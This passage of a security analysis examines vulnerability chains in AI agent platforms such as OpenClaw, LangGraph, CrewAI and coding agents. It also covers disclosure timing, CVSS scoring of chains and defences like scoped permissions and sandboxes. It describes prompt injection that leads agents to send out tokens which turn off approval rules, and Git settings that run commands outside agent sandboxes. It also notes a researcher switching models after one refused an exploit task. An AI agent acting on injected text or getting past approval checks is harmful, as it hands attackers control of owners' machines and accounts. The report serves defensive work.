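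Exclusion lists can also go out of date when an agent starts using the software. Curl's policy excludes attacks that need a crafted command line, because someone who can make a user run one could make them run anything. That reasoning is sensible when a person runs curl, but an agent's owner may permit curl and forbid nearly everything else. An attacker who can influence the agent then controls curl's arguments but can't run other programs, and a bug excluded by the policy might provide the missing step in the attack. A scanner that follows the policy would discard the finding before a human saw it.

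Checking every combination is impractical because pairing each of OpenClaw's 746 closed reports with each of its 535 published ones gives almost 400,000 pairs. Reviewers could instead record the condition that made a closed report harmless, such as "needs the owner's token" or "needs write access to the settings". When a new report describes a way to meet that condition, they would search for closed reports that list it and reconsider the severity of both the old and new reports.

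### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026 OpenClaw's team published a recap of an audit by Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that recap, reports 24 confirmed flaws: 2 high, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. They were spread across 27 private advisories, and the summary doesn't explain why the two numbers differ. The auditors used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to help find flaws, and people reviewed the results. OpenClaw's developers fixed everything that needed action and released the fixes in version 2026.8.1 and in the long-term support version, 2026.7.33.

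Several problems recurred:

- Permissions did not always carry over when one request to an agent set off further steps. A restriction on the person who asked could therefore be missing by the time something acted on the request.
- The software had more than one internal name for the same thing, which led to inconsistent treatment.
- OpenClaw sometimes checked one resource or action and then used another, as it had in the OpenShell races.
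- Long-running agent processes need fresh permission checks, so that an owner who revokes someone's access also stops that person's unfinished jobs.

Suwansathit and colleagues had found similarly inconsistent checks in the 470 advisories. The audit supports their explanation with a different method. The auditors searched the code themselves instead of sorting reports that other people chose to submit.

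The audit was part of a programme that OpenAI announced in June in *Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, confirm them by hand and help write the patches. Participating projects get ChatGPT subscriptions, credits for OpenAI's models and conditional access to its security tool. The announcement does not state what Trail of Bits receives.

As a sponsor, OpenAI has a stake in the results. It employs Steinberger, supplies OpenClaw with computing for its models and supports the project's foundation. It also benefits when its models find flaws in well-known software. These interests do not cast doubt on the 24 findings, because a sponsor who wanted to flatter the project would have preferred fewer. The absence of critical findings is weaker evidence, because the programme's engineers check findings against each project's own threat model before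 settling their severity. The ratings therefore probably reflect OpenClaw's assumptions about whom to trust. An auditor who assumed hostile users on a shared gateway might have rated some of the same flaws higher.

Human review seems to improve the reports maintainers receive. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits called the programme's reports better than every other report that project had received this year, though the company chose which comments to publish. But by November, according to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers had fixed only 506 of the 2,118 reports sent under Patch the Planet, or 24%. OpenClaw, which has paid staff and several corporate partners, fixed a much larger share.

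### When the fix gives the flaw away

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the developers time to fix it, commonly 90 days, before publishing the details. Open-source developers have trouble keeping this embargo to the end because the fix is public and reveals the flaw. For example, the fix for OpenClaw's January token-theft flaw was in the public code about two days before ordinary users could install the new version.

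The risk of attackers exploiting a flaw after seeing its public fix used to be small, because somebody had to notice the change, understand it and write an attack. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the OCaml compiler, argues that AI has removed most of this work. Willison (2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's account from August of a patch that developers had shared for public discussion. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving probes for the same type of flaw, apparently from automated programs that watch public code. Discussing and releasing such a patch normally takes a week or two.

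The timing is suggestive but does not prove the cause, because the probes tried to reach files outside the permitted folder, and scanners routinely send such requests to public websites. Madhavapeddy's second observation, quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), is stronger. Madhavapeddy's own agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download. If a rumour is enough to find an exploit, even a careful embargo may fail before the patch exists.

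Small projects also have less time to prepare. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, said in a discussion Willison drew on that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month. About three quarters contained something worth looking at. GitHub, which used to assign CVE numbers in two or three days, was taking three to four weeks, so rclone's fixes went out before their CVE numbers existed. Attackers can read those fixes immediately, but a company that relies on a CVE scanner may not learn for weeks that it should update.

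Users are worse off when a vendor fixes a flaw without disclosing it, because those on old versions don't know they need to update. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub paid researchers for flaws in their agent tools but published no advisory or CVE. GitHub first dismissed the report it received as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then later paid $500. These products would still look safer than OpenClaw if judged only by the number of advisories.

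### Why the measured intervals have barely changed

Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change so far in the time between disclosure and attack in public records, though it should be falling if attackers can work from a patch within minutes. The number of CVE records did more than double, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026.

| Interval | Source of the dates | Result |
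|---|---|---|
| Report to fix | Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme | Median of 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026 |
| CVE record to listing as exploited | CISA's KEV catalogue | Median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| CVE record to public exploit code | Public exploit collections | Median of 5 days in 2026, against 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025 |
| Patch to first observed attack | The security company Mandiant | Mean of 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025 |

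Mandiant's figures seem to contradict the others. A negative value means the average first attack came before the patch. But the steepest fall happened by 2023, when language models were not yet finding flaws in real software. A few attacks that began long before their patches can also lower a mean sharply while hardly affecting a median.

Lbath and colleagues suggest that the medians may be flat because defenders are handling more flaws at the same pace, or because attackers do not yet use AI at scale or in ways that the catalogues record. AI models can already develop exploits. Claude Mythos Preview has written browser exploits within hours of a public patch, and GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information public on the day of each release.

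Madhavapeddy's observation fits with the flat medians partly because it is timed from the public patch, whereas the KEV measurement starts with the CVE record. If the CVE record appears four weeks after the patch, attackers can spend those weeks exploiting the flaw before the measurement begins. The measurement ends when CISA lists the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. CISA listed one Langflow flaw more than five months after VulnCheck did. Attackers could therefore become considerably faster without changing the KEV median much.

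The records also cover different events. The KEV figures include only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days, and the 2026 figures end with CVE records from mid-July, before Madhavapeddy's post. Probes of an academic's website would be unlikely to appear in them anyway, and a probe is not a successful attack. A median also doesn't show the extremes, such as 20 hours for one Langflow flaw and more than six months for Flowise.

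The medians are therefore good evidence that attacks on the flaws CISA tracks did not generally speed up before the summer of 2026. They are much weaker evidence about small open-source projects since then. Either way, operators have little time to spare. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. They also cite evidence that updating software silently, without waiting for the user, helps only moderately. Silent updates took 27 days to patch half of a large group of vulnerable machines, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

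### Git settings that ran commands in coding agents

In early September 2026, the security company Manifold published eight flaws in seven AI coding agents, four of which still had no fix. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the agents trusted the settings of any folder the user opened. When a coding agent starts, it runs Git in the background to find out which files have changed. A repository's settings can name a program to speed this up, and Git runs whatever program they name.

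The program ran with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent it ran before the user had confirmed that the folder was trustworthy, and in Qwen Code before the user had logged in. The attacker did not have to fool a model, because the folder they supplied already had the command in its repository settings. Cyata's attack on the MCP Git server also put a command in a repository's settings, but that attack needed the agent to write the command.

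The attacker's main obstacle is delivering these settings to the victim. An ordinary Git clone does not copy them, so the victim has to receive the whole folder, for example in an archive, on a shared drive or on a USB stick.

On September 1, Manifold found that Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build and a second path in Claude Code still ran such commands. Anthropic had to fix Claude Code's main path twice, a history like PraisonAI's. It changed the startup sequence in November 2025, but Manifold found the same behaviour in a version from June 2026.

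Publishing a flaw without a patch gives attackers a description they can use, but waiting helps only if nobody else knows about the flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. These flaws were much easier to find. The security company Sonar had described the problem in Claude Code in April, and OpenAI credited three unrelated research groups when it published CVEs for the same weakness in Codex. Longer silence would probably have hidden the problem from users more effectively than from attackers. Once they knew, users of the four unpatched tools could at least protect themselves by cloning a project afresh instead of opening a folder somebody had sent them.

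## What the chains have in common and how their flaws compound

Making a fresh clone of a project protects users of the unpatched coding agents because the attacker's settings never reach their machines. A change at a single step would also have stopped most of the other attacks. In the table, "none reported" means only that no source describes a real attack.

| Case | Entry | Links | Authority gained | Model needed? | Attacks observed? | Change that breaks the chain |
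|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, stolen token | A logged-in owner opens a web page | Control page sends the token away; gateway accepts any site; token turns off safeguards | Commands on the host | No | None confirmed | Never send a saved token to a new address |
| OpenClaw, tool call | The agent reads hostile text | Tool call sends the token away; token rewrites the approval rules | Commands on the host | Yes | None reported | Accept only configured gateway addresses |
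| OpenClaw, Claw Chain | Code already runs in the sandbox | File race or command filter exposes a token; program declares itself the owner | Owner's permissions, files on the host | Only if entry is by prompt injection | None reported | No single change, because the write race works alone |
| LangGraph | A user chooses a search label | Query returns an invented checkpoint; decoder runs its contents | Commands on the server | No | None reported | Stop labels from altering the query |
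| CrewAI | The agent receives hostile text | Docker is missing; tool falls back to a weak sandbox; blocklist omits a module | Code on the machine | Yes | None reported | Stop when Docker is missing |
| MCP Git server | The agent reads hostile text | Git server creates a repository; file server edits its settings; Git runs a command | Commands with the user's permissions | Yes | None reported | Remove the tool that creates repositories |
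| Langflow, public workflows | One request without a login | Single flaw | Control of the server | No | Yes | Run only the owner's workflow |
| Langflow, other users' workflows | A logged-in account | A list gives out IDs; server skips the ownership check | Other users' workflows and keys | No | Attempts | Check ownership on every request |
| Langflow, signing key | One request without a login | Picture endpoint returns the key; key signs an administrator's token | Control of the server | No | Attempts | Return only pictures |
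| Flowise | One request, probably with a token | Single flaw | Control of the server | No | Attempts | Read the settings as data |
| Paperclip, company import | A stranger signs up | User approves their own key; key imports a company; its agent runs a command | Commands on the server | No | EU listing without details | Let only administrators import |
| Ruflo | One request without a login | Single flaw | Shell, keys and agents' memory | No | None reported | Require a login |
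| NemoClaw | The owner opens a web page | Installer opens Ollama to the network; page reaches it by DNS rebinding | Control of the model's instructions | Yes, to act on the planted text | None reported | Check the host name |
| PraisonAI, recipe server | One request without a login | Server fetches a stranger's recipe; unguarded code loads its tool file | Commands on the server | No | None reported | Guard every path that loads tools |

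The table leaves out malicious skills, which criminals did use, because they deceived people and did not need a software flaw.

Nine of the fourteen attacks don't rely on the model. The five with some evidence of real use are all among those nine, and each begins with a request to a server that the attacker can reach over a network. Most of that evidence comes from decoy servers, where a hostile web page that manipulated somebody's private assistant would leave no trace, so it doesn't show that criminals ignore prompt injection.

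In several of the multi-step attacks, one component accepted data as safe because of where it was stored. LangGraph's decoder trusted rows from its own database, and Git trusted settings in the project's folder. This was reasonable until another component let an attacker write to those locations. The first flaw in such a chain can look minor because it only has to let the attacker put data where the next component will read it.

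In the OpenClaw and Paperclip attacks, a credential linked the flaws. The attacker obtained a token or key valid for ordinary work, and the software accepted it for much more powerful actions.

### An invented calculation

Suppose a platform has three barriers between an attacker and the host: a login, an approval prompt and a sandbox. Each has a 30% chance of being open. These numbers are invented for illustration.

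If the barriers are independent, whether one is open does not change the chance that the others are. All three are then open in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%, of cases.

Now suppose that each barrier has five possible flaws, and that each flaw independently has a 30% chance of letting an attacker through. A barrier holds only if none of its flaws lets the attacker through, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The attacker therefore has about an 83% chance of getting past any one barrier and a 58% chance of getting past all three.

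A shared credential has a similar effect without any extra flaws. If an attacker who gets past the login also obtains a token that opens the other two barriers, only the login matters, and the attack works 30% of the time.

| Invented situation | Chance that the attacker gets through |
|---|---|
| One possible flaw per barrier, all independent | 2.7% |
| Five possible flaws per barrier, all independent | 58% |
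| One flaw per barrier, and the stolen token opens both other barriers | 30% |
| One flaw per barrier, and the stolen token opens only one other barrier | 9% |

The five-flaw case also suggests that limited repair time is best spent on a single barrier. Fixing one of the fifteen flaws lowers the figure only from 58% to 53%. Four fixes spread across the three barriers lower it to 38%, but four fixes to the same barrier lower it to 21%. Maintainers can't choose which flaws people report to them, but they can focus their own search for flaws on one barrier.

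The percentages apply to versions of the software, not to individual users. If 10,000 people run the same version with the same settings, a 2.7% chance of a complete chain means a 2.7% chance that all of them are vulnerable, not that 270 of them are.

### Where independence fails

OpenClaw's stolen token is the clearest real example of a shared credential. The developers had already made running the gateway and managing approvals separate permissions, but the token that depthfirst stole granted both. The login, the approval prompts and the sandbox were separate barriers to a manipulated model, but stealing the token was enough to get past all three.

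Different developers can also make the same mistake. The OpenClaw channel adapters that Suwansathit and colleagues examined had no shared code for checking identities, yet many of them trusted changeable names because the readable name was the convenient choice each time.

Several barriers may also rest on the same assumption. After IBM's penetration tests, Eykholt and colleagues asked the development teams what protections they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's team had relied on the owner's approval, a command filter and the company's existing cloud infrastructure, which had previously hosted ordinary applications. All three worked best if the agent behaved predictably, and hostile text in a bug report made it less predictable. The filter also had lists of permitted and forbidden commands, but it skipped the forbidden list whenever a command matched the permitted one, so often only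 one check applied.

An attacker who has copied a key, planted a file or added a false memory can wait for another flaw to appear, so the barriers don't all have to be open at the same time. The chance of getting through at some point in a year is therefore higher than the chance on any one day.

Dependence between a chain's conditions sometimes helps the defender. LangGraph's chain needs an application that uses a single-file database and lets users choose search labels. Teams that serve many strangers may prefer a larger database, in which case the two conditions would occur together less often than if they were independent. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

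### Why separate scores understate a chain

CVSS rates vulnerabilities one at a time. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the body that maintains the system, gives advice on rating chains, but chaining is not a formal part of the score. An analyst who rates a chain should list each flaw and its individual score beside the combined one. The combined score uses the least restrictive attack conditions and the most serious harm in the chain.

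FIRST gives an example with two flaws. Flaw A gives an attacker full control of a machine but requires an account on it. Flaw B lets a stranger run code over the network if a user does something to complete the attack, but the harm is limited. A stranger who exploits B is then on the machine and can exploit A. The chain therefore gives a stranger full control under the same conditions as B. Neither the account requirement in A's rating nor the limited harm in B's applies to the chain.

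The method does not correct errors in the ratings it combines. If an analyst kept LangChain's assumption that the SQL injection requires local access, LangGraph's whole chain would score 7.8 for an attacker with an ordinary account, instead of the 8.8 it scores when the attack can come over the internet.

Analysts also have to be careful with "least restrictive", because picking the easier condition from each flaw could describe an attack that nobody can carry out. LangGraph's decoder flaw allows an attack from a neighbouring network, according to its advisory, but the chain begins with the search. FIRST's example takes all the conditions from the first flaw, which is the safer reading.

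FIRST also tells analysts to count only harm that they are confident an attacker can achieve. If a web server reveals an administrator's password, they should count only the leak unless they know the attacker has somewhere to use the password. This prevents every leak from scoring as a total takeover, but it can give a low score to the flaw that starts a chain. In OpenClaw's case, the assessors knew how an attacker could use the token and gave its theft the worst ratings for harm. A similar leak from a less familiar product might have scored much lower.

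FIRST's advice on rating remote attacks fits agents poorly. FIRST recommends rating a flaw in a document reader as local even if the document came from a website, because the flaw is not in the code that handles network connections. That makes sense when a person must open the file. An agent may fetch and process a hostile page by itself, so anyone who can publish a web page might be able to reach a flaw rated "local".

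Analysts also cannot add or average CVSS scores, because each score reflects a position in a ranking, not a probability or an amount of damage. To build CVSS 4.0, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups. Experts compared the groups, and FIRST used their comparisons to rank the groups with Elo, the rating method used in chess. Five members of the working group then marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and FIRST averaged their choices. A score of 6.9 (medium) instead of 7.0 (high) is therefore a weak reason to postpone a fix.

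Organisations that use severity thresholds to decide which flaws to fix promptly can treat the same flaw differently. The MCP Git server's flaws are rated medium in GitHub's database and high in GitLab's, as SiliconANGLE reported, so a company that promptly fixes only high-severity flaws would fix these promptly if it used GitLab's database but not if it used GitHub's.

The scores in some entries cover the whole attack, as with Paperclip's company import and Langflow's automatic login. This is easier when one project is responsible for every link in the chain. No entry has a score for the whole attack that combines the MCP Git server with a file-writing tool, although FIRST's guidance would let an advisory mention the kind of tool that completes it.

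### When "chain" overstates the danger

One test of whether flaws form a chain is whether fixing one of them stops the attacker from getting what they want. LangGraph's flaws meet this test because, as Porat noted, fixing the injection alone broke the chain.

Ruflo fails this test because blocking one of Noma's later steps would have left the attacker with the rest. The Langflow flaw in public workflows also fails it, since Sysdig says exploiting it takes only one request. Listing everything an intruder does afterwards helps with cleanup, but it can make a missing check look like a sophisticated attack and distract operators from the most important fix.

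Claw Chain only partly passes, because the combined flaws are hardly more severe than the worst one alone. Cyera publishes a score for each of the four flaws, from 7.7 to 9.6, but no combined score. Adding the secrets lost through the read race to the harm from the write race, as FIRST's method suggests, raises the CVSS 3.1 score from 9.6 to 9.9.

The bigger overstatement is about who can carry out the attack. Cyera tells every organisation running OpenClaw to treat the flaws as "Priority 1", install the fixes within 24 hours and replace any secret that OpenClaw could reach. Updating quickly is sensible and takes little effort. Replacing every secret is a lot of work, and owners who used Docker have less reason to do it because neither race affected that setup, although the command filter could still have leaked some keys.

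CrewAI's critical scores similarly assume that Docker is missing. FIRST intends the CVSS base score to describe a reasonable worst case and provides further ratings for known attacks and for the organisation's own environment, but databases usually publish only the base score. Published scores can therefore understate what a platform's flaws do together and still overstate the risk to a typical owner, because they rate severity rather than likelihood.

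### Which links each defence cuts

Ordinary defences are the most useful against the attacks criminals are known to have tried: requiring a login, checking ownership, and keeping the server off the public internet. Five other measures address the links between flaws.

| Defence | Link it cuts | What it leaves open | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate authority for changing protections | A stolen token turns off the safeguards | Theft of messages and keys | Owners need a second credential to loosen a rule |
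| Permissions scoped to each action | Someone uses a tool, key or import beyond its purpose | Misuse of the permitted action | Somebody has to set limits for each task |
| Sandbox on by default | Hostile text leads to commands on the host | Flaws in the sandbox, misuse of accounts | Harder setup, less access to the network and browser |
| Isolated machine | The attacker reaches the owner's personal files | Misuse of accounts the agent can use | A second machine, no direct access to local files |
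| Short-lived credentials | The attacker uses a copied key later | Attacks that finish immediately | More logins, or automatic renewal |

There is little evidence on how well these measures work. Suwansathit and colleagues proposed several defences but did not test them. Akhond and colleagues counted what Reddit users recommended. The most common recommendations were limiting access and isolating the agent, followed by monitoring (14%), checking add-ons (12%), and managing credentials, requiring human approval and restricting the network (10% each). These percentages show how popular each measure is, not whether it prevents attacks.

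In the earlier test, more attacks succeeded on KimiClaw than on OpenClaw with the same model. This is the closest thing to a measurement of a restriction's effect, but the two products differ in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one restriction.

#### Separate authority for changing protections

In the invented calculation, a token that opens one other barrier instead of two lowers the attacker's chance from 30% to 9%. For OpenClaw, such a token could run the agent but not change the approval rules or the sandbox. This would have limited what an attacker could do in both token thefts, but it would not have stopped the write race in Claw Chain, which lets the attacker change the settings file directly.

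The inconvenience is small because owners rarely need to change these settings, though someone away from home might be unable to loosen a rule from a phone. Developers also have to protect any switch that turns a check off. CrewAI's new checks on file paths and web addresses have such a switch, which CrewAI calls an "escape hatch" in its statement to the CERT Coordination Center. Some developers will need it for unusual setups, but the agent should not be able to use it.

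#### Permissions scoped to each action

Akhond and colleagues argue that an agent should receive authority for particular tools, actions and tasks instead of broad access. One Reddit user they quote suggests giving the agent its own GitHub token that can only create pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody reviews. A manipulated agent could then propose bad code but not add it to the project on its own.

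Limits on tools may not be enough, because the filesystem server in the MCP Git attack stayed within its permitted folders. A limit based on the task would have been stronger, since an agent summarising a project has no reason to edit the project's Git settings.

It is hard to decide what each task needs. If the model sets its own limits, hostile text may influence them. If the owner approves each action, the owner has to see and understand it, and the hidden text in IBM's test defeated that kind of review. Akhond and colleagues describe a more basic problem in OpenClaw, reported in a GitHub issue, where owners had trouble checking actions before they ran. The developers addressed this with a screen that shows pending actions and requires approval.

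#### Sandboxing by default

A default sandbox would help most against the simplest attack, in which one prompt injection leads directly to a command on the host. It would add a barrier for owners who now have none. It would not have stopped the January thief, who could have turned it off.

The sandbox also needs strict settings. In the second product IBM tested, the containers did not restrict outgoing connections, and data from earlier sessions stayed in storage, which could have let one user see another's files.

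Strict settings make an agent less useful. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that browser automation needs high privileges and unrestricted network access, which conflicts with isolation. An owner who wants an agent to book flights may therefore have to weaken the sandbox. Allowing only the websites a task needs would be a compromise, but it brings back the problem of setting limits for each task.

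#### Isolated machines

Running the platform on a separate computer or virtual machine protects the owner's personal files even if the platform's own checks fail. This also helps against flaws that nobody has found yet. One of the Reddit users recommends never running OpenClaw directly on a physical machine.

Isolating an agent doesn't protect the accounts its owner connects to it. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on virtual machines and still disclosed private e-mails. An isolated agent also can't organize the files on its owner's laptop unless the owner shares a folder, which exposes everything in that folder again. For owners who mainly want help with e-mail and calendars, isolation is only slightly less convenient, but it leaves the most sensitive data accessible to the agent.

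#### Short-lived credentials

Credentials that expire quickly help when an attacker steals a key to use or sell later, as attackers tried to do on Langflow servers. Quick expiry would have done almost nothing against the January attack on OpenClaw, because that attack took milliseconds and even a five-minute token would still have been valid.

Expiring credentials also suit always-on agents poorly. An agent that works overnight has to renew its credentials without its owner, and whatever it uses to renew them becomes worth stealing. The Langflow attack through a user's browser relied on such a renewal cookie. An expiry time therefore works best on a credential with few permissions.
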